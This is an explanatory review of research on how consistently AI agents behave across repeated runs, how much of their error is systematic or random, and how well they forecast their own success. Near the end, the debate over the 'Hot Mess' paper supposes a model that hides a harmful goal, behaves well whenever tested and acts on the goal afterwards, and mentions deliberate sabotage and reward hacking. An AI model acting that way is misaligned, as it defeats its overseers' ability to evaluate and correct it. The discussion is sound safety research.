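Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions (8,000 runs). Each question requires combining facts from two relevant paragraphs, which the benchmark mixes with eight irrelevant ones. The agent had only three tools, which let it search for titles, retrieve a text or give its answer. Even so, ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model.

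In this table, a question is consistent for a model if the model's ten runs on it followed at most two different sequences of steps, and inconsistent if they followed at least four.

| Model | Sequences per ten runs | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy on inconsistent questions | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
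| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

The last column shows how well variation between runs identified the questions on which a model's most common answer was wrong. Mehta reports the best signal for each model, which probably makes the figures a little too high. The best signal was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the variation in final answers for the other three models, so only Gemini's AUROC concerns steps. Agreement on the second action was close to chance at predicting failure, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60.

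Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, but Claude's and GPT-5's had on only 4–6%. Mehta argues that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run, but the evidence for early divergence comes mainly from Llama. At temperature zero, Llama again varied the most. On a subset of 20 questions, it still averaged 2.3 different sequences of steps in five runs, while Claude nearly always repeated the same one.

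Accepting an answer only if three runs agreed on it raised accuracy to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy barely rose, because its runs often agreed on a wrong answer.

Mehta also drew one run per question at random for each model and ranked the four models by the result. In 29.3% of 10,000 such draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs. This is partly because Claude and GPT-5 are only 1.9 percentage points apart, and Llama and Gemini only 1.5.

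### Stable tools and varying arguments

HotpotQA agents only look things up. Yagubyan gave agents tools that could also take actions, such as sending emails or creating calendar events. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average edit-distance similarity of 0.87. Argument agreement was lower, at 0.69, because the agents varied their search terms, date formats and wording. Their final messages to the user almost never matched word for word. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower tool-order similarity (0.71) than the other five models (0.87 to 0.92). Argument agreement did not differ significantly between models, but it fell from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on vague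 ones such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how agreement is measured. As runs A and B show, moving one call lowers argument agreement at every step it displaces, even if the agent uses the same arguments. Yagubyan acknowledges this problem. Sixty percent of divergences began in the first two calls, but runs had few later calls in which to diverge, since easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and hard ones 3.0.

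When a model's runs of a task had a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. Argument agreement had no significant correlation with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. However, a run counted as correct only if it used certain required tools. A run that omitted one failed and also differed from the runs that included it, so the scoring created part of the link between tool order and success. The scoring also checked only a few key arguments, so it would have missed many errors in the others.

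Ma and colleagues tested the same measures on three models and three other benchmarks and found the opposite. Argument agreement was better than tool order at predicting which tasks an agent would usually solve, with an average AUROC of 0.73 versus 0.67. The number of distinct sequences scored 0.63, and their own measure, which compares actions in shared states, scored 0.81.

Whether it helps to include a tool call's arguments depends on how much the tool's name already reveals. In ALFWorld, about half of all actions are "go to", and only the argument specifies where. Ignoring arguments there reduced the AUROC of Ma and colleagues' measure from 0.91 to 0.81 for GPT-5.4-mini. In AppWorld, where the agents used around 200 different functions, using the names alone worked slightly better than including the arguments.

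### When variation matters

The first three steps of runs A and B only read information, so their order makes no difference to Dana or the user. A third run that followed run A but created the event before checking the calendar might double-book the user. Yet both this run and run B have an edit distance of 2 from run A and the same tool frequencies as run A. Similarly, rewording the email and sending it to the wrong person each change one of the email's two arguments, so both lower argument agreement by the same amount.

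None of the four measures can distinguish harmless from harmful variation, because none depends on what an action does. Different routes are harmless if they lead to the same final state and have no other effects on the way. Variation in side effects, such as payments, deletions and messages, is a problem even if every run completes its task. Yagubyan names duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events as reasons to care about consistency but does not measure either, so a run that sent the same email twice could have passed every check.

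One alternative is to compare what the runs achieve. Bouchard and Chauhan have another language model read two runs and judge whether they reached the same relevant outcome, even if they took different steps. They tested this with five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. Of the consistency measures, this judgement and the overlap between the sets of tools used usually predicted success best, though no type of measure worked reliably for every model and task. Comparing outcomes does not help a developer who needs to reproduce a fault, because even a harmless change in the steps can make that harder.

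### Repeating a wrong solution

Agents can also be consistently wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On many tasks, all five runs submitted a patch and none passed the tests.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
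| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

In one task, the Astropy library converted a certain kind of data without telling the user, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning, and all five of its runs failed. GPT-5 made the same error and also failed five times. Someone who monitors only whether GPT-5 finishes its work would see no failures.

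Mehta describes the failed patches for a task as nearly identical, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the failures recur. The text of GPT-5's failed patches had an average similarity of 0.27 across runs, compared with 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks. Two attempts to fix the same bug will usually edit the same part of the code, so almost any similarity looks large against this baseline. Across all 50 tasks, GPT-5's patches had a similarity of 0.29. If the 0.27 and 0.29 figures use the same measure, its repeated failures were no more alike than its patches in general. Mehta also found that patches from these repeated failures resembled each other more than failed patches on tasks where only some runs submitted one. This comparison is fairer, but it excludes GPT-5, which had no such tasks. So agents often fail the same task every time. They sometimes repeat the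 same misreading too, but it is unclear how often.

The experiment also found little relation between different kinds of consistency. Claude's run length varied least, with a standard deviation of 17.7% of the mean number of steps, but its commands and patches each had a similarity of only 0.13 between runs. Across all 200 combinations of model and task, variation in length correlated only weakly with variation in commands (0.14) and not positively with variation in patches. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta calls consistency a stable property of a model because four models ranked in the same order on HotpotQA and SWE-bench, but that ranking was based only on run length.

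### Does variation signal failure, or are hard tasks to blame?

Task difficulty might explain why varied runs fail more often. An agent finds the answer to an easy question directly, but on a hard one it tries different searches from run to run and is also more likely to answer wrongly. If so, variation would not help a forecaster who already knew how hard each task was.

Mehta tested this on the HotpotQA runs, measuring a question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. Among the 132 easy questions, consistent ones still had higher accuracy for Gemini (by 16.5 percentage points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude. On the 36 hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the four models, because they often gave the same wrong answer after taking the same steps. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because of their form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead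 of "Pasek & Paul". With a more lenient scoring rule, consistent questions again had higher accuracy for all four models.

With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the remaining differences in accuracy. Mehta attributes Claude's result to its high accuracy, which leaves little variation to explain. Even for Gemini, average difficulty is an imperfect control, because a question that is easy for the other models may be hard for Gemini.

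*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. It uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as Gmail and Notion. In 515 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed, and Lee could use 488 of these. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between a run's tools and this list was on average 0.06 higher for successful runs than for failed ones.

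Unusual steps therefore go with failure even when the model and the task stay the same, but the effect is small. Lee calls it causal, but concedes that some unmeasured difference between runs could produce both the unusual steps and the failure. An agent may also turn to unusual tools to try to recover after a run has already gone wrong. The timing fits this explanation, because the gap was close to zero during the first half of the runs and grew mainly towards the end. The timing is also evidence against the idea that most failures begin with a different choice of tool in the first few steps, although Lee compared only tool names and would have missed an early mistake in a tool's arguments.

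Lee's data also show that runs' overlap with the list varied most on tasks that the model sometimes solved, somewhat less on tasks it never solved, and least on tasks it always solved. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine how much runs vary, because if it did, they should have varied most on the tasks the model never solved.

Variation between runs can be a useful warning to a forecaster who doesn't know how hard a task is, whatever causes the variation. But the cause matters to anyone trying to improve an agent by making it more consistent. If the difficulty of the task causes both the variation and the failures, a more consistent agent will still fail, but in more similar ways.

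### Training agents to vary less

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, have tried such training. Their measure starts two independent runs from the same state and compares the actions a and a′ at each later step t. A language model, GPT-4.1, scores each pair as equivalent (d = 0), contradictory (d = 1) or unclear (d = 0.5). The divergence of state s is the expected sum of these scores, with less weight on later steps:

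U(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

They set γ to 0.8. Runs A and B call different tools at the first three steps. If GPT-4.1 treats these as contradictions and the two emails as equivalent, the sum for this pair is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, out of a possible 3.36 for five steps, so the measure penalises harmless reordering heavily. Abichandani and colleagues give the example of two runs that book a hotel and a flight in opposite orders. These runs count as contradictory at both steps, although they end with the same bookings.

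Calculating U directly would take many runs from every state. Abichandani and colleagues instead train a small neural network to estimate it from the text of a run so far. For each pair of recorded runs, the network's target is the disagreement over the next three steps plus its own current estimate of the disagreement after that. They then use reinforcement learning to train the agent to keep the estimated divergence low.

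They applied this to four small Qwen models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on two benchmarks. For the two older models, they describe a test of eight tasks per benchmark, with eight runs of each. They measured consistency by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the runs' progress scores divided by their mean. The coefficient fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5%. It also falls if the agent makes more progress on average while its runs remain just as spread out.

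The exception was the 7B model on τ²-bench, a successor of τ-bench, where the coefficient rose by 14%. The divergence between its runs, which GPT-4.1 scored directly after training, did not fall either. On one task, the agent became more consistent by failing more often. Its average progress dropped from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation also fell, which matches a change from three successes in eight runs to one.

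The reward doesn't prevent this, since an agent that does the same useless thing every time has a divergence of zero. Abichandani and colleagues think their agents avoided this extreme because the network learned from the runs of a competent agent. On the other benchmark, ToolSandbox, training reduced the 7B model's coefficient of variation from 0.38 to 0.28, but the share of runs that completed their task also fell, from 29.7% to 25.0%, a difference of about three runs in 64. When the researchers gave equal weight to a reward for progress, completion returned to 29.7% and the coefficient rose to 0.37.

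## Are an agent's errors systematic or random?

Some of an agent's failures happen every time it attempts a task, while others happen only on some attempts. Someone who has seen a consistent failure can expect it again, but can only estimate the probability of an intermittent one.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is systematic and how much is random, and how the proportions change as tasks get longer and models get larger. They infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics have disputed both the measure and the inference.

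### Bias and variance

Statisticians usually apply the bias-variance decomposition to a model that they train many times. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model fixed and sample its answers to the same question many times. Bias is then the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. With squared error, the two add up exactly:

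error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both sums taken over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A model that always picks B differs from the correct answer in two places, so its squared error is 2. Its average answer is B, so all of this error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

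Another model picks one of the four options at random. It is wrong three times out of four, so its average error is 1.5. Its average answer puts 0.25 on every option, which gives a squared bias of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A score near 1 requires an average answer that is nearly right, and the average of many random guesses is not.

### Thirty samples per question

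The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The research dates from summer 2025, so it includes none of today's leading models.

| Task | Samples | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), multiple choice | At least 30 per question | The model's answer, or its probabilities for the options, with the right option |
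| SWE-bench Verified, coding by an agent | 30 runs per task | The unit tests that the code passes, with a full set of passes |
| Safety questions with options | 30 per question | The model's answer with the one labelled as safe |
| Safety questions without options | 30 per question | The model's answers with each other |

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples consisted of three samples for each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. The measured variance therefore includes variation from the choice of examples as well as from random sampling.

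The main multiple-choice measure is not squared error. Hägele and colleagues asked the three commercial models how probable each option was, and scored the logarithm of the probability given to the right one. The error again splits into two parts, this time using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

error = KL(target ‖ average answer) + average of KL(average answer ‖ single answer)

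The average answer here is a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The Brier score gave similar patterns.

On SWE-bench, each task comes with several unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the code's behaviour. A run produces a list of ones and zeros for passed and failed tests, which is scored by its mean squared difference from a list of ones. For safety questions without answer options, a separate model converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These questions have no fixed right answer from which to measure bias, so Hägele and colleagues report only how spread out the embeddings are.

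A check of the sample size used 100 answers per GPQA question from o3-mini. Averages over the whole benchmark settled at about 30 answers per question, but estimates for individual questions may not have settled by then.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, split them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for all the frontier models, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. The open safety answers also mostly varied more when the reasoning was longer. In an extreme example that the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected.

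Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called the result trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes. But a higher error rate doesn't necessarily make the errors more random. A model may give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, as happened on some of the hard HotpotQA questions in Mehta's experiment.

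Hägele and colleagues also split the samples for each question at their median length to separate length from difficulty. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, as did SWE-bench runs with more actions. Average accuracy hardly differed between the halves. A monitor can therefore infer little from an unusually long run about whether the agent will fail, but errors in such a run are less likely to recur.

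*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the split. A long chain of reasoning can make a plausible case for several of the options, while a short one may justify only one or two. Longer answers would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. The experiment can't rule this out, so the correlation doesn't establish that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic. A forecaster can still use the correlation under either explanation.

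Giving models a larger reasoning budget through the provider's interface, however, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps a model notice and correct its mistakes. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning, but found no clear pattern.

Averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence far more. The researchers drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and compared averages of up to 32 answers. As expected from theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging four answers reduces error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Agents often can't use this method, because actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated and averaged.

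### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence rose, although they call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on MMLU. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

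Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function had four variables and was much steeper in some directions than in others. After training on 20,000 recorded searches, each model took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the models got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

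This experiment provides little evidence about whether repeated runs differ, because the models always chose the most probable next token. The variance presumably comes from different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem. The small models had low variance partly because they got stuck. The February 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a model too weak to reach the target isn't pursuing a wrong goal, even if its error counts as bias.

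The remaining evidence on scale comes from a survey. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper, proposed in an essay that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence and six more by coherence, and the entities that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other. The rankings reflect the impressions of eleven people, and a commenter pointed out that the question about coherence mixed two ideas: having a single goal and not working against oneself. For example, a company could pursue many goals efficiently.

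The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. The LessWrong post calls this selective, since incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall trend depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three main settings showed a clear rise. But those two, the survey and the artificial optimiser, are the least informative about language-model agents. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

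### How the pass rate enters the measure

Part of any change in error-incoherence follows from accuracy alone. Take a task that an agent can only pass or fail, score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the pass rate. The average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Together they make 1 − p, and

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

| Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
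|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model whose success rate on this task rises from 10% to 50% becomes five times as incoherent simply because of how incoherence is calculated. At 99%, its few errors are almost entirely incoherent, yet anyone can predict its next result with near certainty. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that an agent is hard to predict. Outcome consistency, by contrast, is the same at success rates of 10% and 90%.

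Over several pass/fail tasks, error-incoherence is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run would have succeeded on a second attempt. It can fall as a model improves. Suppose a model answers each of nine questions correctly 80% of the time and always fails a tenth question because its answer key is wrong. The model's error-incoherence is 0.51. A better model answers each of the nine correctly 98% of the time and still always fails the tenth. Accuracy rises from 72% to 88%, but error-incoherence drops to 0.15 because the faulty question now causes most of the errors. Hägele and colleagues assume that their benchmarks contain no wrong labels.

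The identity holds exactly for each unit test in the SWE-bench measure. For the benchmark as a whole, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass in another run, with the tests weighted so that each task counts equally. It can't be calculated from the usual SWE-bench score, which counts a task as solved only if all its tests pass. Some tests check that existing features still work. If an agent fails one of these in only one run out of 30, that failure counts as 97% incoherent, whereas failures on a test it never passes count as 0%.

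A test that fails every time counts as pure bias, even if the agent writes a different wrong patch in each run. So bias on SWE-bench can mean a repeated misreading of the task or a lack of ability, and the measure can't distinguish between the two.

The identity doesn't always hold for multiple choice, because wrong answers can differ from each other. If a model picks single options and its wrong answers all fall on the same one, the Brier version of error-incoherence is still p. If they spread evenly over three wrong options, it is 1/3 + 2p/3. When a model states probabilities instead, error-incoherence can differ even if the average probability given to the right option is the same. On a question with two options, a model that gives each 50% in every sample has no variance and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that gives the right option 90% in half the samples and 10% in the rest has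 an error-incoherence of 0.42 under the KL measure.

The Qwen3 models, however, seem to have answered with a single letter. The KL measure becomes very large when the right option has zero probability, even though Hägele and colleagues replace zeros with 10⁻¹². If all of a model's wrong answers fall on one option, its error-incoherence is about 0.11 when it is right 10% of the time, 0.67 at 40% and almost 1 at 60%. Larger models will therefore look more incoherent if they sometimes solve questions that smaller ones nearly always fail. On easy questions, the errors that remain as models improve can be mainly persistent ones. Rising accuracy alone could thus produce the whole pattern of results on easy and hard questions, even if larger models fail in the same way as smaller ones.

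The finding on reasoning length is harder to explain this way. On any single pass/fail item, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, but measured error-incoherence was higher. Arithmetic could still partly explain the increase if the errors on easy questions come mostly from a few that the model always gets wrong.

### Recurring failures on other benchmarks

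Other experiments have found that many errors recur. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. If a Mistral model made an error on one set, it was 3.0 times more likely to make an error on the other. The figure was 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times for Gemini. *MortarBench* attributes the vast majority of errors to false beliefs rather than random variation.

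The ratios alone don't show that an agent's errors are systematic. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on nine tenths of its tasks and half the time on the rest. It is then about 12 times as likely to fail a task after failing it on the previous run as after succeeding, because the earlier failure suggests that the task is one of the hard ones. But the agent doesn't fail any task every time, and it would succeed on a second attempt after 57% of its failures.

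*CausalDS* (2026) gives more direct evidence from agents that answered questions about cause and effect in data, with three runs per task. Data-science mistakes that occurred in at least one run occurred in all three 51.9% of the time, compared with 35.6% for reasoning mistakes and 8.3% for tool or runtime failures. A single figure for the share of an agent's errors that are random would not show these differences.

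Errors can also follow a pattern across tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in templates for mathematics problems and recorded single answers, not agent runs. In three examples, one value accounted for 81–86% of a model's failures. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on one problem, for instance, came when the problem mentioned exactly one cup of water. A forecaster who knows the pattern can tell which versions are risky, even if the model doesn't always fail them.

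### Accidents or wrong goals?

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues give an example of the kind of accident they expect, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that language models don't naturally optimise anything and have to be trained to do so, and that random deviations build up over a long run unless something corrects them. Lee found that failed runs diverge from successful ones mainly towards the end, which is consistent with this build-up but doesn't establish the cause.

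The paper supports the first step by noting that almost none of the possible systems of this kind are optimisers. The LessWrong post replies that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces ones that do. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says it illustrates his point, because every desirable property takes work to achieve. He adds that AI companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but don't deliberately change the balance between bias and variance.

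The inference covers only goals that nobody trained the model to pursue. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model deviates from its training objective and how far that objective deviates from what its designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. But Hägele and colleagues expect it to dominate when designers specify an objective badly, as more capable models eliminate the other errors. They therefore consider research on reward hacking relatively more important.

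Critics also object that the word "incoherence" suggests confused reasoning or a lack of stable goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is random play, so an excellent player's losses would look incoherent. One of the researchers agreed that the term caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team revised the blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

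Another objection is that the share of random error doesn't measure how much harm the systematic part could do. The LessWrong post describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why that should be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one run to the next. That is plausible if all its errors are equally serious, but an agent's error-incoherence can be close to 1 even if 1% of its errors are deliberate sabotage and the rest are typing mistakes.

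Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the finding on variance but argues that it can't support conclusions about governance, because the benchmarks would miss a model whose answers slowly drift from reality while staying consistent. (She founded a company with a method for detecting such drift.) Repeatedly checking the model against correct answers would reveal the drift as bias, but organisations often have no such answers for the work they give to AI.

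*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation but still choose badly. The post proposes repeating failed runs, either with the relevant information inserted just before the decision or with an explicit prompt to ask for more, to see which errors disappear. Its author expects lost information to explain most of the incoherence, but has not run the tests.

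The sharpest dispute concerns a model that hides a harmful goal. The LessWrong post says the paper assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, arguing that such a model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which counts as bias. One commenter adds that a capable system with a wrong goal would have little reason to act at random, so inconsistent errors are evidence against such a goal, though he calls it extremely weak. These arguments apply only if the harmful behaviour occurs during measurement, because a model that behaves well in every test and acts on its goal only afterwards produces no error to decompose.

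## Can an agent forecast whether it will succeed?

Users could still manage an agent whose failures are hard for them to foresee if it warned them before it failed. A customer-service agent that predicts it will mishandle a refund could pass the request to a person, and a coding agent that gives its patch a low chance of working could ask for a review. Research on self-prediction goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Self-prediction is harder for agents because their success depends on many steps and on what their tools return.

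### Before, during and after a run

An agent can forecast its success before, during or after a run. Its forecasts often don't improve from one stage to the next, even though it has more evidence at each.

On a short task, a reasoning model can solve the problem before it forecasts whether it will succeed. If asked how likely it is to solve a small programming problem, it can write the whole program in its hidden chain of thought, check it, and then report 95%. That figure is an assessment of a finished answer rather than a forecast, and it comes too late to save the work of the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore switched hidden reasoning off for short tasks, so their results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on. Long agent tasks avoid the problem because a model can't work out the contents of unopened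 files by reasoning.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model first estimated its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, after a warning that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. It wrote the program in a separate conversation. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, although several of them ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

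In another experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. On average, half the contracts were for tasks that all the models could solve and half were for tasks that none could, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. By the ninth contract, all the models still forecast success more than half the time. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless earned much more than at the start, mainly because they declined more contracts, while their ability to rank the tasks hardly improved.

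Declining contracts at random can't produce a profit, so these models must already have had some ability to distinguish good contracts from bad ones, but their forecasts had been too optimistic for them to use it. Their decisions also mostly followed their stated probabilities, which is evidence that those probabilities reflect something the models act on.

More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much larger one, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone, then attempted each task up to 32 times. The table shows the results on TBLite, a set of 100 tasks. The average forecast and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

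| Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast at the model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder, overconfidence rose to 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

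GLM-5.2 looks much better calibrated than Qwen3.5-9B. It was less overconfident because it succeeded far more often, even though its average forecast on TBLite was higher. On one Terminal-Bench task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

On TBLite, none of the three models had a better Brier score than someone would get by always predicting that model's average success rate. The models may still have been able to rank the tasks, since overconfidence raises the Brier score even when the ranking is good. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether they could.

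### Better calibration without better discrimination

Suppose an agent succeeds on 22% of its tasks and forecasts 77% for every one of them. Its expected Brier score is

0.22 × 0.78 + (0.77 − 0.22)² = 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47

If it forecasts 22% for every task instead, the second term becomes zero and the score falls to 0.17. The calibration error drops from 0.55 to 0. But the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because identical forecasts can't rank the tasks. The forecasts now match the agent's overall success rate, but they don't show which tasks it will fail, so a user with time to check only a few results would have to pick them at random.

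Users can also correct this kind of overconfidence. If past runs show that an agent succeeds 22% of the time when it forecasts 77%, they can treat a 77% forecast as 22%. No such correction improves how well the forecasts rank tasks, because tasks that had the same forecast before still do afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues found the same difference between calibration and discrimination on GAIA.

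The figures of 22% and 77% come from a real agent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. A separate agent built on the same model then forecast whether each attempt would succeed. Before the run, this agent could read the code but not execute it. After the run, it saw the finished patch and either reviewed it normally or was told to look for bugs.

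| Model (success rate) | Forecast | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 35 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After, ordinary review | 39 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 26 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 77 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After, ordinary review | 55 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
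| | After, looking for bugs | 40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| | After, ordinary review | 34 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Constant forecasts equal to the three success rates would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than any of the nine in the table. Gemini's ordinary reviews averaged 77% but scored worse than the constant 77% forecast in the example above (0.65 against 0.47), because their variation from task to task was almost unrelated to the results and only added error. Before the runs, Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%.

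All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the run than in an ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that it could find the exact name of a setting. After seeing the patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. But the evidence for a general pattern is weak, because none of the differences is statistically significant and there were too few successes to distinguish most of the AUROC values clearly from chance.

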